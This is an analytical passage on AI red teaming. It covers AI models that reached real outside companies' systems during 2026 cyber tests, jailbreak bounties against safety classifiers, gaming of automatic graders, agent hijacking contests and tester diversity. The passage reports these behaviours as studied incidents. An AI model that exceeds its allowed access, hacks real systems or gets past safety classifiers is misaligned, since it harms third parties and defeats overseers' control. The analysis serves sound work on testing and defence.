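Irregular was responsible for the environment, but the companies described the failure differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). OpenAI (2026) also described a misconfigured environment and said it would keep working with Irregular. Anthropic called the failure a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's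 case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test*).

Anthropic's account is the most convincing of these because it explains why neither company caught the mistake. Irregular left the connection open, but Anthropic wrote the instructions telling Claude it had no internet access, without checking that this was true. Anthropic also didn't monitor the tests closely enough. A developer that lends out a model with its cyber safeguards switched off has good reason to check which systems the model is accessing, even if another organisation owns the test environment.

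Google did not disclose its incidents until the Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google argued that nobody had been harmed and that its model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak, because companies that offer bounties have invited people to test them. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security start-up Corridor, objected that models were "doing actual cyberattacks". Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few leading developers with no such lapse on record, although that record had been wrong for seven weeks.

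Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, blames human oversight for the clash of names and says the problem came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular also says it waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had not commented publicly, although Irregular had already told it about the breaches and later described them as the same problem.

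Outside specialists criticised Irregular. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that an outside reader could not check anything in the company's post. It gave no total number of incidents and no dates for the promised improvements. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before it offered testing services. The Record had earlier reported that Irregular would not clarify whether there were undisclosed incidents. Google's confirmation in September showed that this had been a reasonable question.

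Irregular's most useful disclosure may be that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, so staff working to that deadline could easily have missed them. But nobody checked the internet connection before starting, and neither the deadline nor the rarity of the incidents explains that.

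The UK AI Security Institute had a similar failure, though no commercial contract was involved. In tests that began on 25 July, it deliberately gave models internet access but did not tell them clearly how they could use it. It later identified 19 unauthorised actions, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noticed unusual activity after three days and contained it within about an hour. It then published the number of incidents, when it detected them and which models were involved, and promised an independent review. Its public funding may have made it freer to report the failure.

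### What the developers changed

By early August, Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tested, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This makes the tests safer but less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a model that fails in a sealed network might succeed outside it.

Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models and resumed it with new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices that it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to:

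- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the task is possible, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for another way.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not touch. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, whereas "you do not have internet access" is a claim that may turn out to be false.
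- Monitor the model continuously, and stop the test if it goes outside its limits.

These conditions address what went wrong in July much better than a general promise to be careful would. But Anthropic describes them as commitments it asked for, and does not say whether it wrote them into contracts or what happens to a tester that breaks them. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees the scope of tests, approves internet access and learns of incidents. Irregular planned to record each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients, which should make another misunderstanding less likely.

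### How an audit differs from red teaming

A red teamer tries to make a system fail, while an auditor checks whether an organisation's records and conduct meet a standard or match what it has told other people. At the pharmacy chain, a red team would try to get a dangerous dose out of the chatbot. An auditor would ask how the chain chose its ten testers, whether it launched the version they had attacked, and what it did about the six bad answers. The auditor might never type a message to the chatbot, but would need to see documents that red teamers rarely get.

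OpenAI's "methodology review" falls between the two. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose files anyone can download and alter, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the training in response, published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

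The review probably told readers more than a small, underfunded replication would have. But the reviewers judged evidence that OpenAI had produced and selected, and OpenAI decided which of their recommendations to follow. An audit with real authority would let the auditor choose which records to inspect and hold the developer to a standard it could fail.

An auditor is well placed to catch problems like the accidents at Irregular. Someone whose job was to check that the environment matched its description could have found the open connection without any skill at attacking models. Anthropic has since planned an independent review of its incidents by METR, and in July it was discussing giving METR access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. METR would be investigating a company whose cooperation it needs to test future models.

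## How do piece rates, hourly pay and prizes affect the results?

Suppose the pharmacy chain has $1,000 to spend on its ten testers. It could pay $5 for each of the 200 attacks, pay each tester $25 an hour for four hours, or give $1,000 to the first person who gets the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. The results would probably differ, even with the same testers and chatbot.

At $5 an attack, testers earn more by working fast, so some will send the same message with a word or two changed, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. At $25 an hour, they have time to think but no financial reason to try hard, and anyone who hopes for more work has a reason to please the chain. A prize makes people try hard, but only at what the rules reward. If the prize is for finding a dangerous dose, a tester who notices that the chatbot reveals other customers' prescriptions earns nothing for reporting it. Someone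 who searches for four hours without finding a dangerous dose also earns nothing, and has no reason to write down what they tried.

### What the same money buys

Published figures allow a rough comparison. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk rates come to $1.50 to $1.90 a conversation, so 38,961 attacks would cost about $58,000 to $74,000. For GPT-4, paying 50 experts $100 an hour for the 10 to 40 hours each that Murgia reported would cost $50,000 to $200,000. Both totals are only illustrative because they assume one rate for everyone in each group.

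At ten conversations an hour, the money spent on crowdworkers buys about 3,900 hours of work and tens of thousands of attacks, many of them nearly identical. That suits a developer who needs training data. The money spent on experts buys between 500 and 2,000 hours and far fewer attacks, but some of the experts can tell whether an answer about a nerve agent is correct.

A prize fund can buy more hours than the same money spent on experts' fees. Anthropic paid $95,000 in a 2024 bounty, and testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, which works out to about $20 an hour. Individual testers could not count on that rate, because the bounty paid for successful answers, not time.

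### Thousands of people for a few minutes each

The DEF CON challenge of August 2023 had more testers than any hired team. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, organised it with SeedAI and the conference's AI Village. Its report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, counts 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models over two and a half days. Participants sent and received over 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other developers supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

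The organisers hoped the event would attract people whom AI developers rarely consult. They forecast more than 3,000 participants, including 120 community college students, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. Even with the lower turnout, the participants were a much broader group than the academics and professionals who tested GPT-4.

But each participant did little testing, averaging seven or eight conversations of about ten messages each. The conversations covered 21 topics, so if people had spread their efforts evenly, each model would have had about 100 conversations on each topic. That is enough to find common faults, but it would probably miss a flaw that takes a skilled person 30 hours to find.

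Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere or Google, whose models were among those tested, and the organisers let their corporate partners review the report before publication. The authors say they did the analysis independently.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

Anthropic ran its 2024 bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Testers attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by new classifiers that checked users' messages and the model's answers and blocked dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the search for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Anthropic set ten questions and offered up to $15,000 a report, depending on how many the model answered.

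None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, even though Anthropic accepted answers with half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports got answers to more than six. However, the classifiers were too strict for a real product, since they would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. The bounty showed that a very cautious filter could withstand this group of testers, but it did not show whether a filter that customers would tolerate could also withstand them.

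In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the model withstood the attacks for five days. In the last two days, four entrants got through all eight questions, and one of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak.

| Test | People | Effort | Prize money | Outcome |
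|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty, 2024 | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | $95,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 | One universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's agent competition, March and April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | Over 62,000 successful attacks |

The demo and the bounty used different questions and gave different feedback, so the table doesn't show that an open contest works better than a private one. In the demo, an automatic grader told entrants whether each answer was good enough, while people in the bounty usually got one round of feedback and one more try. A real criminal would get no such feedback and would have to test the instructions in practice.

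The total hours spent on the bounty are also uncertain. Anthropic estimated them from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. To check the logs, it paid testers $50 for each survey in which they reported their hours, and told them that the payment did not depend on the answer. The surveys were a cheap way to collect this information, which testers have no reason to provide when a prize is the only payment.

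### When testers attack the scoring

In the 2024 bounty, an automatic grader compared each answer with a list of points that an unguarded model would normally cover. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest reports mostly exploited this grading. A long answer could earn credit by covering many technical topics, even if much of it was harmless or irrelevant. The testers responded sensibly to these rules by learning to beat the grader more than the classifiers.

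Some of the partial successes were less dangerous than their scores suggested, so the classifiers may have been stronger than they appeared. But testers spent time on the grader that they could have spent looking for a real way through. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that testers got paid once they reached half the detail, so those who could have gone further had little reason to. A higher payment for a fully detailed answer would have given them a reason to continue.

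The choice of questions also mattered. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions, but only four on the hardest. If Anthropic had picked ten questions as easy as the easiest one, someone might well have won the full prize. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered, which is a better criterion than difficulty.

Someone also has to decide whether a win is genuine. In the demo, Anthropic judged only one of the four successful methods clearly universal and another borderline. It paid all four entrants, including two who had not qualified for the advertised prizes. A less generous developer could save money and protect its reputation by interpreting the rules strictly.

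### Paying for as many wins as possible

The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the 2025 agent competition on Gray Swan's Arena together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Automatic graders made the first decisions, which contestants could appeal to the institute's experts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated situations, such as a medical clerk that must not reveal one patient's records to another. Every model repeatedly broke its rules in all the situations where contestants tested it.

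The organisers gave prizes for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a target. The prize for totals works like a piece rate that pays only for success, so contestants had good reason to reuse attacks that worked. They could reuse one attack by swapping in a different harmful request, and that attack succeeded on 58% of the target behaviours for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

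Reuse was more informative here than among Anthropic's crowdworkers. A criminal will reuse a method that works, so a developer needs to know how well it carries over to other tasks and models. Attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. Once researchers know this, though, further repeats of the same attack add very little. To build a lasting test from the 62,000 successful attacks, the researchers filtered them with a stricter judge and took at most five for each combination of model and behaviour, which left 4,700.

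The prizes for first breaks instead encouraged contestants to attack targets that nobody had beaten. The organisers also hid the models' names so that contestants could not single out a company to embarrass. Offering several kinds of prize was sensible, because any single scoring rule would have led contestants to neglect some part of the search.

Success rates from such a contest are hard to compare with those from other tests. Just over 3% of attempts succeeded, but the average success rate per session was 12.7%, presumably because a session could include several attempts. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition and warned that this might have inflated its success rate. By then, contestants had spent weeks practising on the other models and could start with attacks they already knew worked.

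A later DEF CON challenge tried to reward importance over quantity. *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains that the organisers wanted major flaws in a language model instead of one-off tricks. Its author won the grand prize, which went to the best single submission. A contestant competing for that prize does better to spend a day on one serious problem than to report 50 small ones, but the judges have to decide which problem is the most serious.

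### All or nothing at OpenAI

OpenAI's biology bounties reward a much narrower achievement. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biological and chemical risk. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do this with several jailbreaks. OpenAI said it might also pay for partial success, but promised no amount.

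For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI cut the ten questions to five and listed only the $25,000 prize, again with partial awards at its discretion. In its announcements, including the one that doubled the reward in July, OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part in any of these bounties, how long they spent or whether anyone won.

All-or-nothing rules make sense if the main fear is a beginner who needs help at every stage of making a weapon. A method that works on four questions out of five might leave that person stuck, but a developer would still want to know about it because someone else could work out the rest. Anthropic's 2024 bounty handled this better. Its payments rose with each question answered, so a tester who got seven answers knew the report was worth money.

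OpenAI also promised the GPT-5 prizes only to the first finder. This encourages people to report quickly, but anyone who expects a stronger competitor to succeed first may not enter. A second person who independently finds the same flaw would help the developer judge how easy it is to find, but can expect no reward.

OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of misuse across its products, has different exclusions, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). A report that an attacker can take control of an agent qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. Known issues, flaws that are easy to find and ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify.

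These limits save OpenAI's staff from sorting through thousands of trivial or unrepeatable reports. But if a criminal hid an attack that works only one time in ten on a web page that 1,000 people's agents visited, it would take control of about 100 of them. The bounty gives testers no reason to report that attack unless they can make it work half the time. A low number of qualifying reports would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI's agents are safe.

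### Who enters, and who gets paid

Contests attract people who have spare time, enjoy the challenge and can afford to earn nothing. For its 2024 bounty, Anthropic selected 405 of 800 applicants based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. They included professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. Fewer than half became active, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 messages and having the classifiers block at least three.

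Prize money goes to even fewer people. In the public demo, four of the 339 entrants shared all of it and the rest earned nothing. A small share of the crowdworkers also produced much of the output, but those who contributed little were still paid for it. Contest organisers get most of their testing free, as long as enough people think they might win.

Winning a prize becomes harder as safeguards improve. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later bounty rounds in which four testers got one of Anthropic's older systems to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one tester did so against a newer system, and it took 100 hours. A specialist who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would give up $2,700 for 27 hours' work and $10,000 for 100. If the prize were $15,000, the specialist would need about an 18% chance of winning to break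 even on the older system and a 67% chance on the newer one.

With a fixed prize, the best testers may leave just as the model gets harder to break. An unclaimed prize could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the money was too little for the work. OpenAI doubled its biology reward, which was a reasonable response to this problem, whatever the company's reasons.

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in one bounty round found a universal jailbreak for a cheaper version of the classifiers, but expert red teamers outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The experts' skill, time or tools could explain the difference as easily as their pay. Still, the bounty either hadn't reached everyone capable of breaking the system or hadn't given them enough reason to try.

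Some people test models for reasons other than money. People attacked Anthropic's demo for two days before the company offered any prize, and Nathan Labenz says he tested GPT-4 for two months without asking for a fee. Volunteers like these may try things that a paid tester would consider a waste of time. But a developer can't rely on them to cover a dull or unpleasant subject, which is easier to assign to someone paid by the hour.

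### Why numbers still help

An open contest can attract several thousand people, a more varied group than a hired team of 40 can be. People with unexpected skills can enter on their own, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance whom to invite. Contestants also have less reason than a regular supplier to go easy on the developer, because they get paid for finding flaws in its system.

Outsiders can find problems that the organiser didn't mean to test. One report in Anthropic's 2024 bounty seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, which let some text through after they had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers themselves, but a criminal could still have exploited the mistake.

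Prizes are therefore a good way to look for unexpected flaws, while hourly pay is better for making sure testers cover a list of known risks. A developer could combine them by paying each tester a fee for covering set subjects and recording failed attempts, with a bonus for serious flaws. The fee would make it worth a tester's time to write a careful report even after finding nothing. This would cost more than a contest, because the developer would also have to pay the 335 people who didn't win.

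### Waiting for a better reward

A skilled tester who finds a flaw can delay reporting it. The next bounty might pay more, a rival programme might also pay for the method, or the tester might need it for research or a future contest. Once the tester reports it, the developer will usually try to fix it, and the tester then can't sell it again.

OpenAI's July 2026 prize increase could have rewarded testers for delaying a report. Someone who reported a winning attack on GPT-5.5 in June could expect $25,000, while someone who waited until after 9 July could expect $50,000. The first-finder rule makes waiting risky, but a tester who had known about the increase would have gained on average by waiting if the chance of losing the prize in the meantime was below 50%. In practice, testers would have had to guess about the increase. This is an inference from the rules, not evidence that anyone waited.

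In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in another programme, its Security Bug Bounty, which covers flaws in the company's software. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the new rates also applied to reports awaiting a decision. OpenAI promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Testers who expect the same treatment next time will have less to gain by holding back a flaw until rewards rise.

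The increase also gives security specialists a reason to work on software instead of models. The new maximum for one exceptional software flaw, $172,000 with bonuses, is more than three times the top biology reward and about the same as the agent competition's entire prize fund. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports and gives larger bonuses to testers at higher levels of a loyalty scheme. According to Pogorelec, the company considers reliable demonstrations of flaws useful to the engineers who have to fix them. A loyalty bonus may keep good testers coming back, but it also makes people working for prizes somewhat concerned about keeping the client's goodwill, as hourly workers are.

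### How much is known about pay itself

None of these projects varied testers' pay while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of incentives must be inferred from individual cases and from what testers had reason to do. The crowdworkers' repeated messages and the bounty hunters' attacks on the grader fit their incentives well, but neither shows how the same people would have behaved under another pay scheme.

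Anthropic's demo doesn't show whether its prizes helped. The company announced them on the third day, and the first entrants broke through on the sixth. The money may have attracted better attackers or made people work harder, but entrants had also had more time to learn from their failures and might have succeeded that weekend without any prize.

The later bounty rounds have a similar weakness. Testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 messages to Anthropic's older classifiers and two in 226,000 messages to the newer ones. If both systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about a quarter of the time. The next version had almost the same rate as the newer classifiers, at five flaws in 569,000 messages. But Anthropic had by then changed both the questions and the structure of the bounty, so the similar rates don't show that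 the two systems were equally strong.

A proper experiment would recruit testers, assign them at random to a piece rate, an hourly wage or a prize, and give them all the same model, questions and deadline. Independent judges who did not know how anyone had been paid would then count the different flaws found under each pay scheme and rate how serious they were. Anthropic has already run tests with enough people for this.

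OpenAI may have data that come closer to an experiment. When it doubled the GPT-5.5 reward on 9 July 2026, it kept the test's original terms until 27 July, so for 18 days testers could attack the same model for twice the money. OpenAI could publish the number of active testers, their hours and the quality of their reports before and after the change. New applicants and testers' growing experience would complicate the comparison, but it would still be better evidence about pay than these contests have produced so far.

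## Does it matter who the testers are and which languages they speak?

Testers can't notice a mistake in a language they can't read, however well they are paid. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot also answers questions in Spanish, and sometimes leaves the English word "once" in its instructions for taking a medicine. In Spanish, *once* means eleven. A Spanish-speaking tester might find this mistake in an afternoon, but ten testers who speak only English could miss it for a year because they would never ask a question in Spanish.

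OpenAI's mostly Western GPT-4 testers, for example, could have missed a prejudice they had never encountered. More hours from the same kind of tester would not help find it.

A person's background could affect both the attacks they think of and the answers they recognise as harmful. The pharmacy chain needs someone who knows Spanish both to get the bad answer and to see what is wrong with it. Spanish-speaking testers would achieve little if a reviewer who knew only English marked their conversations. So far, researchers have better evidence about how background affects people's judgements of answers than about how it affects their attacks.

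### How STAR assigned the attacks

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, measured the two effects separately. In it, 313 people spent 3,236 hours, about half of them attacking a language model and half judging the results. They all lived in the United States, and the 8,360 conversations they produced were all in English. To avoid rewarding people for rushing, the researchers paid for time, at or above the local living wage.

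A program wrote the instructions for each attack by combining up to five elements:

- a rule for the model to break, such as a ban on promoting hatred;
- how aggressive the tester should be, from low to high;
- a kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information;
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting;
- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

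Half the attacks on each targeted group were to come from its members and half from outsiders. Two annotators then rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. For hate speech and stereotypes, the researchers normally chose annotators from the targeted group. They gave medical conversations to medical professionals and conversations about public affairs to fact-checkers.

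If the two annotators' ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before adding a rating. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings because a majority vote can hide a minority view. Overall agreement was still no better than among earlier crowdworkers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, but the explanations helped show why people disagreed. For example, some thought that a story containing a stereotype promoted it, while others thought it didn't. A developer can settle such disputes by writing a clearer rule.

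Assigning targets also showed that some combinations of race and gender made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, although neither race nor gender did alone. Broader categories would have hidden this pattern. Exploratory tests suggested that the model did worse on some groups of non-white women.

### Where the testers went

Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of conversations from STAR, Anthropic's crowdworkers and the 2023 DEF CON challenge. They added real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior, and sorted everything into 20 themes.

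Anthropic's workers, who had open-ended instructions, concentrated on crime and sexually explicit stories. DEF CON's participants often tried to get passwords and personal data. STAR's testers concentrated on racial and gender bias, as their instructions intended. But their work was not spread more evenly across themes than that of the other groups, since the three largest themes made up about 56% of STAR's sample, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Assigning targets lets a developer choose what testers look for, but doesn't guarantee that they search more widely.

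Such instructions can also limit testers to harms that their writer has thought of. Advice and recommendations was the most common theme in the conversations that users flagged, at about 30%, but three quite different groups of testers all paid it little attention. It made up just over 1% of STAR's sample and less than 1% of each of the other two. The comparison is rough, since the conversations came from different models and STAR did not set out to cover every subject.

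### Group members and outsiders compared

| What the researchers measured | Group members | Outsiders | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who thought the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Annotators who thought the model broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

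The clearest difference was in judging hate speech, where outsiders reported failures in about nine percentage points fewer conversations than members of the targeted group did. For stereotypes, the gap was only three percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

The combined figures for the two rules are less reliable. The paper gives 45% for group members, but its figure for outsiders is 30% in the text and 39% in the table. The 30% is almost certainly a mistake, since outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule separately. Even 39% is slightly too low to be an average of the two.

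The hate speech result also has a weakness, because only 17% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes were judged by both members and outsiders. The two groups judged different conversations in the rest, so some of the nine-point gap could come from differences between the conversations.

The annotators' explanations suggest that members and outsiders differed in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. Members objected more often to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders tended to let pass. Outsiders gave the model more credit for disclaimers and refusals, but were more likely to object when it failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A developer who used only one set of annotators would therefore miss some kinds of failure and get a different total.

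The study found no significant difference in success between attackers who belonged to the targeted group and outsiders. This is good evidence that outsiders can attack a given target about as successfully as members, but much weaker evidence that attackers' backgrounds don't matter, because the instructions told everyone which group to target. An outsider who would never have thought of testing for prejudice against Hispanic women had to do it anyway. Similar success rates could also hide differences in the harms that members and outsiders found.

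A better test would let members and outsiders choose their own targets, then count how many different harms each group found. Anthropic's 2022 data doesn't allow this comparison because its demographic survey was anonymous.

### A prejudice from South Korea

In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, and their graduates face discrimination in hiring and even in dating. STAR's categories of race and gender would never have led a tester to look for this prejudice. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to test chatbots for it.

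Each participant had a 20-minute introduction and then 45 minutes to attack a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. They rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful, 16 as failed and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. Many drew on discrimination they had encountered or heard about. One, a private tutor, had learned from older colleagues that some parents wanted only tutors from prestigious universities.

Participants also objected to replies that an outsider might have accepted. Some replies treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the graduate to overcome it alone. Participants consistently rated these as harmful, even when the chatbot was describing a real inequality.

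The 52 successes show that chatbots could produce this prejudice in ways that the people it targets found harmful. No outsiders took part, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse. Participants also judged their own attacks, so the effect of background on attacking can't be separated from its effect on judging. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes, with a correlation of 0.49, but they may have been better attackers or quicker to see harm in the same replies.

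### What the work cost the participants

Kim and colleagues gave participants questionnaires before and after the task. Distress and negative emotions rose sharply. Participants also felt worse about how others saw their group, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because of their reactions.

Some participants took the chatbot's insults as society's opinion, because they knew developers train it on so much human writing. One said that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Another, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of trying to get a chatbot to call his group inferior.

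These reactions occurred despite precautions. The researchers had excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the sessions. A tester who did this work every day without these protections might suffer much more.

Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and were willing to do it again. Fourteen thought that 45 minutes was too short. Participants said they felt proud of their successes, had become more critical of chatbots and felt they were protecting other people from the same treatment. They received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, about the same as Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers in 2022.

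The study had only 20 volunteers and covered one prejudice, so its results may not apply to other groups. Nobody did the same task about a group they didn't belong to, so the distress may have come from reading abuse in general rather than abuse about oneself. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants to see how long the distress lasted.

Kim and colleagues suggest rewarding testers for finding good replies as well as bad ones. This seems worth trying because a participant whose attack failed would still have achieved something, and the developer would learn which answers the people concerned found respectful.

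### Languages and regions

Two GPT-4 testers found problems that a team of English-speaking Americans might have missed. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, told Murgia that she tested the model in English and Farsi, and that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. She wrote the prompts in both languages, so a difference between testers can't explain the result, though the article gives no figures for the gap. She also found open stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in later versions.

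Boru Gollo, the Nairobi lawyer, said the model once "acted like a white person talking to me" and gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. This is a judgement about tone, and a white American reading the answers might not have noticed anything wrong. Nobody reported asking other testers to rate them, so how far people would have agreed with Gollo is unknown.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of attacks. One had asked a model whether long phone use would harm his eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese answer was reassuring. Another struggled to decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

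A Korean interviewee pointed out that speaking a language is different from sounding natural in a culture. Replying "that's a good question" is common in English but odd in Korean. An awkward phrase is a minor fault, but a tester who lacks the cultural knowledge to notice it could also miss an insult.

A developer could find some of these problems cheaply by translating its existing attacks and comparing the model's answers across languages. This might show that a model invents more facts in Farsi, as long as someone who reads Farsi checks the answers. But translation wouldn't produce an attack about *jibangdae* unless the existing attacks already covered the subject, so the developer also needs people who know South Korea.

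Counts of the languages testers speak can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers spoke 45 languages between them, but a tester who speaks Swahili may have written only in English during the project. The number of conversations in each language would be a better measure of how well a team had tested the model in that language.

### Who does the work in practice

The 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had much less varied backgrounds than their locations suggest. All had trained in computer science, and none had done red teaming with specialists from other fields. They rarely considered who a risk would affect, such as children or older people. Eight had people check their results, but most interviewees reported no particular criteria for choosing these judges. One described his judges as well educated, with a good understanding of English.

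Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets and so adopted their creators' ideas of what counts as harmful. One interviewee who built a new dataset about social stigmas kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Other researchers who reuse that dataset will inherit its gaps, even if they live elsewhere. Fifteen interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study is a better guide to academic research than to testing at the largest AI companies.

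Diversity can also come about for bad reasons. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming or related work, and concluded that this work often falls to students, recent graduates and women. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. On another, the whole red team was four part-time interns. A woman at a technology company said managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained about its effects on them. Managers apparently thought women were less likely to quit.

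The evidence for the claim about women is limited, because it rests mainly on one woman's account and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar pattern in AI ethics work. Their interviews show that the pattern occurs in some workplaces, but not how common it is.

Junior testers may also lack the authority to get their findings accepted. One interviewee's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester tried to get the model to repeat terms from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive ones compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. A more varied team would make little difference here, because the list defines what counts as a failure.

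### Whether identity is a good guide to knowledge

Choosing testers by identity assumes that members of a group know more about the harms it faces, but many don't. Two of Kim's 20 participants found stereotypes about their universities very uncomfortable, while two others said they weren't uncomfortable at all. A scholar of hate speech may know more about a prejudice than most of the people it targets. Broad labels such as STAR's single "Asian" category make the problem worse, because a Korean American won't necessarily recognise an insult aimed at Indians. STAR's results for attackers also give no reason to expect group members to be better at breaking a model.

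This objection is convincing when applied to attackers. A developer can usually check for the knowledge it needs by testing applicants' Farsi or asking what they know about university prejudice in South Korea. Someone who does well is useful whatever their background, though such people will often come from the group or region concerned.

The objection is weaker for judges. No answer key exists for deciding whether a remark is hateful, so a developer can't test applicants and hire the most accurate. STAR's hate speech result suggests that selecting by group membership, despite its faults, finds people who notice things that others miss. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the people targeted by a remark have a stronger claim to decide whether it is offensive, which is a moral argument that doesn't depend on their being better at spotting offence.

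Even so, group members disagree with one another, and a developer may have trouble finding enough of them. STAR's researchers failed to recruit as many Asian men, Hispanic men and non-binary people as they wanted. For a small group or a language with few speakers, one or two people might judge every conversation, and readers could mistake their personal opinions for the group's. Developers could reduce this risk by using several judges from each group and having outsiders rate the same conversations. Publishing the success rates from both group members and outsiders would show how much the result depends on who was judging.

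## What may testers disclose, and what does secrecy do to the evidence?

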